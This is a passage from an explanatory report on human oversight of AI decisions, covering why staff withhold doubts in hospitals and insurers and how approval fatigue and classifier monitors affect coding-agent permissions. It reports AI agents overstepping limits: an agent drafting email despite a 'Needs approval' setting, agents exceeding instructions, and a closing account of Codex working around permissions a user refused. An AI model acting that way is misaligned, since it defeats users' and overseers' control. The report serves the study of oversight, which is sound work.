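These percentages reflect what researchers have studied, which may differ from what matters most on a ward. Some factors encourage people to speak up, some discourage them, and others involve trade-offs, as when a nurse weighs the danger to a patient against the damage to a working relationship.

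An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014), lists more specific influences on whether staff speak up, including how much risk they see for the patient, how clear the situation is and whether management supports them. Lack of clarity is a particular problem for overseers who are still hesitating, because those who notice a problem first have the weakest case to put to a superior.

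Psychological safety may help least at that early stage. In a study that Montgomery and colleagues describe, radiation oncology staff read five scenarios about a patient with a pacemaker, each closer to disaster than the last. Staff who felt safer were more willing to report near misses, but the effect was strong only when the event came close to harm. AI oversight may not work the same way, but if it does, members of a team that feels safe might report near-disasters and still keep vague early doubts to themselves.

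### What managers do once someone has spoken

Staff also learn from what happened to the last person who raised a concern. *Management responses to staff speaking up in the NHS* (Ghorbankhani, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of how managers respond, nine of them in the United Kingdom. Managers responded better when they listened actively, had clear procedures to follow, and worked in an organisation that treated problems as something to learn from. They responded worse when they avoided confrontation, when policies differed between departments, or when they had too little training for a complicated case. When managers do not respond, staff may turn to formal whistleblowing.

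Most of the original studies were qualitative, and Ghorbankhani and colleagues did not assess their quality. The review therefore lists conditions that seem to help or hinder, but it does not show how often managers ignore concerns or how much any one change would help. It cites three English inquiries, into care at Mid Staffordshire, at Morecambe Bay and in the maternity services that Donna Ockenden investigated. All three found inadequate responses to staff concerns and serious harm. Inaction alone can teach people that speaking up is pointless, even without a hostile step such as a psychiatric referral.

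A manager's reaction can also decide whether a remedy works. Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces*, describe a programme of staff forums that failed at 7 of 25 sites, each time because a leading physician or manager would not give up control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. They also review executive walk-rounds, in which senior leaders visit wards to hear concerns. In one long-running programme, the hospital resolved 96% of the issues staff raised, and 73% of those issues had not come to light by other routes such as incident reports. Elsewhere, executives responded poorly and staff lost faith in the walk-rounds, and in one British study the visits turned into inspections.

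### Do the remedies work?

Training people to speak up has a disappointing record. In 2016 Raemer and colleagues published a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop on conversational skills for anaesthetists, with presentations and a role-play exercise. There was no statistically significant difference in speaking up between those who took the workshop and the control group. Jones and colleagues quote the trial's conclusion that such behaviours are "deeply rooted and difficult to change, at least with education alone". A single trial of a short workshop cannot rule out that longer training works, or that a ready-made script for challenging a colleague helps when the whole workplace uses it.

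Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of interventions, and most had inconclusive results. Some training did better. In a controlled study, registered nurses who worked through scenarios with support from their peers improved their speaking-up scores, while the control group did not. In another, anaesthesia nurses and trainee doctors spoke up more after assertiveness training than after ordinary teamwork training. But most of the studies measured attitudes, or behaviour in a classroom or simulator, and attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. In one study, training improved medical interns' knowledge and attitudes but did not change their behaviour. Korean medical students became more confident about pointing out colleagues' errors but not those of senior doctors.

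The most encouraging result came from ten American hospitals that ran workshops and shared their experiences online. Six improved their culture substantially, and their risk-adjusted death rates fell further than those of the other four. However, all ten had the same programme, so something else about the six may explain both improvements.

Psychological safety seems a natural target. Grailey, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, write that it improves innovation and error prevention, and *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety and Patient Safety* (2026) links its absence to silence, underreporting and hidden errors. However, by February 2024 Montgomery and colleagues had found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with recorded outcomes or observable actions instead of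 staff's own ratings of safety.

Five of the nine studies found a significant relationship, but their results were inconsistent. In psychiatric units, for instance, lower psychological safety among staff was associated with more physical restraint, but higher psychological safety was associated with more seclusion. The other four found no significant link, including one that looked at bloodstream infections from central lines. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin and mixed to say whether psychological safety makes patients safer. Nurses made up 88% of the participants, and eight of the studies were American. Several used reported errors as the outcome, which may reflect staff's willingness to report as well as the number of errors.

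There is still a sensible case for making it safe to speak up, because overseers cannot help if their doubts never reach anyone. However, a good survey score does not prove that the outputs are safe.

### A procedure for a team that supervises AI

All this research concerns objections that people raise with other people. Studies of staff speaking up against an AI recommendation are still rare, and the direct evidence comes mostly from accounts such as those of Adam Hart and the Polish job advisers who avoided correcting their profiling tool. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) proposes an experiment on a related question, in which about 2,000 consultants would be randomly assigned to a human coach, an AI agent that asks for their concerns every week, or no structured channel. Tamme and Levin suspect that the agent may gather more useful suggestions but leave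 people feeling less heard. The AI in this experiment collects staff concerns, so even a clear result would not show whether people dare to contradict an AI.

An organisation can still check whether members of its own team are keeping doubts to themselves by using methods from the hospital research. The idea that these methods work as well for people who supervise AI is an inference. Somebody outside the reviewers' line of management should run all three steps and keep the raw answers.

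**An anonymous survey.** Staff are more likely to give useful answers about a recent period than about their general courage. *What inhibits “speaking up” for patient safety among healthcare workers?* (2024), a survey of 474 staff in Malaysia, used separate scales for how often people noticed concerns, voiced them and withheld them. The distinction matters because a person who never withholds a doubt may never have one. For an AI-supervised team, the questions might be:

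- In the past four weeks, how often did you approve an output while you still had a doubt about it?
- How often did you raise such a doubt with someone who could act on it?
- How often did you keep one to yourself?
- If I stop an action and the system turns out to be right, do my managers hold it against me?
- Can I question an output before I can prove that it is wrong?

Survey results from a small team can reveal individual answers. The consulting firm in Tamme and Levin's proposal starts its weekly survey once a team has three members, but if all three give the same answer, anyone who sees the results knows what each of them said. Their experiment would also use a persistent identifier to link each consultant's survey data to performance ratings, which makes sense for their research question but would ruin a survey about withheld doubts.

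People can also stay silent in the survey itself. In one hospital study that Montgomery and colleagues describe, many nurses chose the neutral answer on psychological safety, and the researchers suspected that some feared personal blame. At the consulting firm, 60% of staff responded in 2025, and only about 19% of surveys in a sample month contained a written comment. Missing and neutral answers are therefore a reason to look further, since they don't show that people are content.

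Interviews can reveal obstacles that a survey misses. When one hospital introduced a surgical checklist, staff said in the survey that they had met no barriers to speaking up, but in interviews they described several, including intimidation within teams. The interviewer should ask about the last doubt the reviewer did not voice: what the output looked like, what seemed wrong with it, who could have acted, and what the reviewer expected that person to do. The interviewer should also ask what settled the doubt, because in Hofling's study half of the nurses who complied had noticed the dose and talked themselves out of worrying about it.

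The right fix depends on why the reviewer kept quiet. A reviewer who had nobody to ask needs a colleague on call, and one who expected no response needs a manager who replies. A dozen interviews can reveal the common reasons, but not how common each one is. Before the first interview, the interviewer and the organisation should agree on how to pass on a doubt about ongoing harm without revealing who raised it.

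An organisation can compare the doubts reviewers admit privately with those they admit on the record. After each decision in a random sample, it asks the reviewer whether they still had a doubt when they decided. For half of the sample, chosen at random, the answer goes into the ordinary record. For the other half, it goes only to the independent person, and the reviewer knows this. Since the question is the same, any difference between the halves beyond chance comes from who will see the answer.

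Suppose reviewers admit to a doubt in 60 of 400 private answers (15%) and in 24 of 400 recorded ones (6%). The gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 13, so reviewers are leaving many doubts out of their recorded answers. The organisation needs only the totals, so no manager has to learn who doubted what. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because reviewers who distrust the promise of privacy will deny their doubts both times.

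Planted errors make the method more informative. Say a team meets 60 of them, objects to 30 and approves 30. The log shows a hit rate of 50%. If the private answers show that reviewers had doubts about 12 of the 30 errors they approved, the reviewers noticed 42 of the 60, or 70%. Better training might help with the 18 errors nobody noticed, but the other 12 require a change in what happens to people who object. Because the numbers are small, the true share of these approvals that hid a doubt could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%. This version also requires matching private answers to cases, so the independent person must hold the key and destroy it afterwards.

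The team should hear the results soon, along with at least one thing management will change because of them. An organisation that does not intend to act on the answers would do better not to ask, because Jones and colleagues found that when executives promised to respond to concerns and then did not, staff became less willing to take part in later efforts.

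## Checking a workflow for steps that penalise objection

Reviewers may approve an AI recommendation despite noticing an error because, in many workplaces, questioning the machine is harder for them than agreeing with it. An auditor can measure the difference by following one recommendation from the screen to the resulting action and noting, at each step, any extra work or penalties the overseer would face for agreeing or for objecting.

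### The cost-of-doubt audit

The auditor takes two real cases from the records, one that an overseer accepted and one that an overseer contested. The auditor traces both to the end and compares five kinds of burden they imposed.

| Cost | What to compare | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes to agree and minutes to doubt, including waiting | Timestamps |
| Forms | Explanations required on each route | The screens themselves |
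| Permission | Whose consent each choice needs | Protocols, and the last ten requests |
| Blame | What followed a wrong agreement and a wrong override | Incident and disciplinary files |
| Targets | How one justified override changes the overseer's score | Appraisal documents |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer must clear 60 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. When reviewers doubt an item, they spend four minutes reading the file, three filling in a form and 20 waiting for a supervisor. A reviewer who hesitates at 11% of items, like the first one in the earlier worked example, will do this about seven times a shift and lose more than three hours. Only the reading could reveal an error, so the first steps to question are the form and the wait, which add 23 minutes each time.

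The auditor should also ask overseers what they think happens to people who object, because overseers act on that belief even if it differs from the written rule.

### Permission to override

Melissa Beebe, the nurse at UC Davis who questioned the BioButton, also received a sepsis alert she believed was wrong, because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Beebe said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol. She would have needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could have faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, despite the added cost and risk of infection, and the test was negative for sepsis.

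UC Davis, however, told the Journal that the protocols are recommended but not required, and that a nurse who feels strongly that one makes no sense for a patient should use clinical judgement and contact the physician. It said nurses face no discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care."

Both accounts include a call to a physician, and they conflict mainly over discipline. An auditor could check how many nurses had overridden an alert, how long the physician took to respond and what happened to the nurses who were wrong. Even if the hospital's account is right, a lenient policy does little to help a nurse who expects punishment.

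The protocol may have been reasonable despite the negative test. Leukaemia and its treatment weaken the immune system, and missing a case of sepsis is far worse than drawing blood unnecessarily, so even a small chance of infection could justify the test. But by Beebe's account, she needed someone else's consent to act on her own judgement and did not need it to act on the alert.

Other nurses report similar barriers. In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 registered nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in their patients' interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. The union campaigns on this issue and its respondents may not be typical, so the figures are better evidence that such rules exist than of how common they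 are.

### A reputation for being difficult

Objecting to the BioButton, the chest sensor that UC Davis tried and then dropped, may have hurt the nurses' standing. The hospital had called the device "transformational". Beebe had a right under the union contract to request a formal discussion of it, but she told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers to the nurses' questions. Her impression was that managers saw the nurses as resistant to technology. This remains unconfirmed because the hospital's reply addressed only how the device compared with its existing monitors.

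Firmer evidence comes from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that used an algorithm to predict the length of nursing-home stays. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it for Stat in 2023, in a series that was a Pulitzer Prize finalist. Former employees told them that managers pushed back when staff tried to extend care past the predicted date, and questioned whether staff who did so repeatedly needed retraining. These managers treated disagreement with the algorithm as a gap in the employee's training, although the account comes from former staff who spoke anonymously.

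An auditor can check whether a workflow penalises objection by reading the last ten questions staff asked about a system and the managers' answers. If the file contains a comment about the questioner but no answer to the question, asking probably did the questioner more harm than good.

Vague questions deserve an answer too. Researchers at Columbia University built a model that predicts a patient's deterioration from how often nurses check on the patient and from notes such as "seems off". Becker's Hospital Review reports that, in early results, the model predicted deterioration five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. Nurses' unease can evidently be informative well before they could justify it to a manager.

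### Targets that reward agreement

NaviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping their patients' combined stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. One case manager had 27 patients. If each had a projection of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and together the patients could exceed it by only 4.6 days. A single patient who needed another week of intravenous antibiotics would put the manager over that limit unless others left early. The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon returned to hospital, so a patient whose recovery failed early could improve the case manager's score.

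The target was only one of the things that discouraged objection. Case managers could recommend more care, but a physician reviewer made the final decision, and those who spoke to Ross and Herman said most of their requests failed. In 2021 employees complained in internal messages that reviewers were overturning recommendations for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Supervisors also counted patients' appeals against each case manager. Amber Lynch, whom the company fired in 2023 for missing her goals, said a supervisor told her that her number of appeals was too high.

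UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors base adverse decisions on Medicare criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. Even if all of this is accurate, the target could still suppress objections, because case managers decided whether to ask for more care, and a medical director cannot grant an extension that nobody has requested.

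Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota in November 2023. Two claims survive, for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes those decisions, and the court has not yet resolved that dispute. In the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge told the company to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for its post-acute care coordinators from November 2017 onward. An auditor would want the same records because they could show what happened to coordinators who missed the target.

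A trial is at least a year away. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because the judge let the defendants amend their answer and asked both sides to propose further extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 1 September 2026).

The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a 90% error rate. As Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, the complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate among patients who didn't appeal.

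### Rejecting claims in seconds

The reported problem at the insurer Cigna was how quickly doctors agreed with an automated system. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that the system, called PxDx, flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and that company doctors then rejected the flagged claims in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Potter, the lawsuit against Cigna alleges a rate of about one claim a second.

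Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken the doctors 25,000 hours. A doctor who stops for five minutes to read one file falls about 250 claims behind, so the process discourages doubt even if no manager forbids it. Some or even most of the rejections may still have been correct, since speed alone does not show that a code mismatch was a bad reason to refuse payment, but the doctors' signatures add almost no evidence either way.

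Cigna says that the process checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures and speeds up payment to physicians. It also says that nobody is denied care, because the review takes place after treatment, but the patient may still be left with the bill.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say Cigna's physicians denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case and let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).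 By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to share depositions with a second class action in Connecticut, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Neither the Cigna case nor the UnitedHealth case has produced a finding that the company's process was unlawful.

### When silence counts as consent

In some systems, the machine goes ahead without the overseer's agreement unless someone stops it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank included this arrangement in the ten levels of automation they set out in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it informs the human of its choice before acting, "in plenty of time to stop it". When Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000, the sixth level gave the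 human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

A veto window works for an overseer who has already decided that something is wrong. Hesitation comes before that decision, so an overseer who is still thinking when the window closes has approved the action by default.

A simple model shows how much the length matters. Suppose that a reviewer takes m minutes on average to settle a doubt, and is equally likely to settle it in any given minute. If the window lasts w minutes, then

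share of doubts still open when the window closes = e^(−w/m)

The first reviewer in the earlier example hesitated at 12 of the AI system's 20 errors. If settling a doubt takes four minutes on average and the reviewer vetoes every error confirmed in time, the results are as follows.

| Window | Doubts that run out of time | Errors stopped, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | 2.7 |
| 4 minutes | 37% | 7.6 |
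| 10 minutes | 8% | 11.0 |
| 20 minutes | 1% | 11.9 |

The reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in every row. With a one-minute window, more than nine of the 12 errors go through despite the reviewer's doubts, and the log may record them as approvals.

If the reviewer vetoed everything that seemed doubtful, they would have to defend about 98 vetoes of correct decisions for every 12 of wrong ones. Requiring approval would stop all 12 errors but delay those 98 correct decisions. A veto window can therefore be reasonable when errors do little harm and delays do a lot.

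Overseers often have less time to object than the nominal window. Richard and colleagues point out that people who monitor automation need time to work out what the system is doing before they can intervene. In one of their military scenarios, the system's output determines how many items an officer must watch, so the officer has the least time for each item when operations are busiest. In the model above, if three items arrive together and share a four-minute window, each gets 80 seconds and time runs out on 72% of doubts.

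An auditor can count objection windows that expired without a response separately from active approvals, then lengthen the window for a random sample of decisions. If vetoes rise in that sample, the shorter window probably didn't give people enough time to object.

NaviHealth's process had a slower version of this default. Care coordinators timed their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. Ross and Herman compare the process to an assembly line that staff had to stop to get a patient more care. A physician still had to issue the denial, so payments didn't end just because nobody objected.

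### Who answers for a mistake

An overseer who overrides a system and turns out to be wrong has made a visible personal decision. One who wrongly agrees can often point to the system or the protocol. Let q be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, O the blame to expect for an override that proves mistaken, and A the blame to expect for an agreement that proves mistaken. An overseer who wants to avoid blame will override only if

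q × A > (1 − q) × O, or equivalently q > O / (O + A)

If mistaken overrides and mistaken agreements bring equal blame, the overseer overrides when the system is more likely wrong than right. If the punishments are equal but every mistaken override is discovered and only one in ten mistaken agreements is, the overseer needs to be 91% sure the system is wrong before overriding it. Yet if a mistaken agreement does nine times as much harm as a mistaken override, an override is better for the patient whenever the chance that the system is wrong is above 10%. A workflow that rechecks overrides but not approvals creates this gap even if no one intends it.

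Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested part of this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors and judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce that risk. The participants judged short written scenarios, and a hospital's disciplinary process may work differently.

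Blame can also fall on an overseer who agreed. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and shields the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and shields the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

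Most wrong agreements do no dramatic harm and nobody traces them, but after a disaster, investigators look for whoever approved the action. An overseer therefore faces a likely rebuke today for a mistaken override and a small chance of ruin later for a mistaken agreement. Many people will probably respond to the threat of a rebuke, so agreement can still seem safe. The auditor can compare what happened after the last few mistakes of each kind. If the files contain no mistaken agreements, the most likely reason is that no one looked for them.

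### Where delay kills

Defenders of strict protocols can reply that these protocols save lives, and there is good evidence for this in sepsis. Seymour and colleagues (2017), in *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis*, studied 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death. For a patient with a 20% risk of dying, that is an increase to about 20.6%. But the study was observational, and it found no clear link between deaths and how quickly the initial fluids were completed, the treatment in dispute in Adam Hart's case.

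If the extra risk rises at a constant rate, a two-minute pause to examine the patient adds about one death in 5,000 such cases. Waiting 40 minutes for a physician's permission adds 20 times as many. So the evidence on delay is a strong reason to avoid slow permission routes, but only a weak reason to avoid a brief look at the patient.

Treatment can also be fast when clinicians often disagree with the system. Smith's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes a warning system that five hospitals used for two years. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of its nearly 32,000 alerts and confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated, so they routinely rejected alerts. Prompt confirmation was still associated with faster antibiotic treatment. The system also showed the factors behind each alert, which the researchers thought was one reason clinicians adopted it.

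Penalties after the event are harder to justify by the need for speed. Disciplining a nurse for an honest mistake saves no time for that patient. It might deter needless pauses in future, but it will also deter useful ones, and an employer can learn which effect is larger only by measuring what the pauses catch. The insurers' cases involve no comparable emergency. Shorter nursing-home stays have benefits, including a lower risk of infection, and one former naviHealth coordinator supported the algorithm for that reason. But there is usually time to read the file before a stay ends, and spending five minutes on a claim does not delay treatment that has already happened.

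For each extra burden the workflow places on someone who objects, the auditor can ask the responsible manager to name the harm it prevents and show some evidence. The manager could justify requiring a nurse to call a physician before skipping a sepsis test, provided the physician answers quickly, but almost certainly could not justify threatening discipline for any override that proves wrong.

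## Choosing which approvals to ask a person for

An overseer who faces no penalty for objecting can still approve something dangerous if approval requests come too often. A coding agent may request permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something harmless. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine requests. The most detailed figures on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

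### How agents ask, and how people answer

Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes several settings. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In plan mode, the agent reads the files and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Current versions of the product start interactive sessions in auto mode unless the user or employer has chosen otherwise.

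*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over. In one test, Anthropic's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval".

People who do get the prompts often stop reading them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved by default and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee noticed that the requests were all similar and said, "after that, I stopped caring". These are self-reports, so people probably read requests less carefully than they say.

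Others turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Testing whether users notice dangerous commands requires showing them prompts that contain some.

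### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

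| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, although the people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers missed the command near the beginning. Some may not have understood it, and others may already have had a habit of clicking yes.

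They also had little to lose, because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully, or less carefully if a deadline is three hours away. Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and it published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

The experiment measured catches but not false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports separate tests of an earlier version of the classifier that measured both. It blocked only 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones by the company's employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

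People did much better in another setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. They saw few prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal, which gave them good reason to stay alert. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, partly because an unwanted post differs from a destructive command. Still, Yan's result suggests that 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention.

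### The case for leaving people out

There is a serious case against protecting hesitation over single commands, because people rarely hesitate when they should and an automatic check that doesn't tire does far better. Keeping the person as a second check would barely help. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

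The earlier rule for when a pause pays, with harm H and cost c, shows how much this matters. Let p now be the chance that an action is dangerous, and a the share of dangerous actions that only the person would stop. Asking pays when

a × p × H > c

In the experiment, the share of dangerous actions that the prompt stopped (a) was 13.6% without a classifier and about 0.6% (6 in 1,053) with one. Suppose a prompt takes up 10 cents' worth of attention and one action in 10,000 is dangerous. The prompt is then worth showing if the harm from a dangerous action would exceed about $7,400 without a classifier, or about $176,000 with one.

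Asking for too many approvals can let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges 25 requests reliably and then deteriorates. When every action went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions did. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the percentages mean little. But the mechanism is plausible, since a reviewer worn down by harmless requests has less attention left for a dangerous one.

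Evidence from real use is weaker. In sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose different modes may be doing different work.

Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent confirmation that auto mode resists attacks, because a harmless-looking instruction to run a software package can hide code that steals data.

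The case for automating approval of routine commands is strong, because requiring a person to approve each one gives an organisation a record of consent but very little protection.

### Where people do object

Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single prompts. A plan concerns something they know well, namely what they wanted and how they would like it done. *Permission modes* labels the negative answer "No, keep planning", so many rejections are probably requests for changes rather than warnings of danger. The rejection rate shows that people read plans and disagree with them, but not that they would notice a dangerous step. Anthropic could test that by planting one in a plan.

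Experienced users seem to change when they object rather than stop objecting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than newcomers, but also interrupted the agent more often.

Plans can also reveal risks that no single request would. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an action alone may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent may be permitted to open a customer list and to send an email, but doing one after the other could leak the list.

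However, the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and switch to auto mode in a single response, so the plan may be the last thing they examine before the work is finished. The software should compare later actions with the approved plan and ask for approval again when the agent departs from it.

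After its experiment, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the technology company Gusto, who leaves auto mode for such work and verifies each action by hand. Engineers at two other companies keep control of reviews or messages that go to other people. The article is Anthropic's publicity, but customers who praise a feature have little reason to invent exceptions to it.

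### Sorting the decisions

An organisation can begin with a few hundred recent permission requests, group them by kind, and ask three questions about each kind.

1. Can someone undo it? The answer depends on the setting as much as on the command. Restoring a deleted file takes seconds if a saved version exists, but the same command can destroy unsaved work for good. Nobody can take back a leaked password.
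2. How bad is the worst plausible mistake, and who would suffer from it? A change that costs the developer an afternoon needs less protection than one that exposes patients' records.
3. Does the decision depend on something only a person can supply? In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on a remote server. The user may have meant only the local ones.

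The third question matters because a person knows what they agreed to, while the classifier is known to misjudge this. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The answers suggest who should decide, and when:

| Kind of decision | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, little harm | Reading project files | No request, but keep a log |
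| Easy to undo, needs judgement | Editing code, drafting replies | Review in a batch |
| Serious harm that a rule can describe | Sending passwords outside the company | Automatic block |
| Depends on the aim or the method | Redesigning a database | Review of a plan |
| Hard to undo, serious harm, needs judgement | Deleting customer records | Single prompt to a person |

If nobody knows whether an action can be undone, it should be treated as irreversible. Different steps of the same job may need different handling. For example, a person who has approved the plan for a new database should still get a separate prompt before the agent deletes the old one.

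In a batch review, the agent completes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes at once, so the reviewer can judge how they fit together. This suits only work that someone can still reverse, because the review comes afterwards. Reviewing a plan first is better when an early mistake would spoil everything built on it. For long tasks, one review at the start may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the end result, although this preference doesn't show that they caught more errors.

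Prompts to approve a single action should be rare, and should describe the action's effects instead of the command. "Permanently delete 4,200 customer records; no backup exists" gives a reviewer enough information to question the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse an action and how.

Letting users write their own rules in advance, as a way to reduce prompts, worked badly in Yan's experiment. Another group of 35 participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, against about 60% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named recipient and asking about all others. For reversible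 actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Like any veto window, a countdown would be a poor choice for irreversible actions.

The organisation should then count the remaining prompts. If a reviewer would still face 50 in a session, the tester experiment is a reason to sort them again. The software should not stop asking just because someone has said yes many times. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a deadline rather than a settled preference.

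### What the agent should do after a refusal

Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said. The agent may have found a legitimate alternative, but the interviewee couldn't tell.

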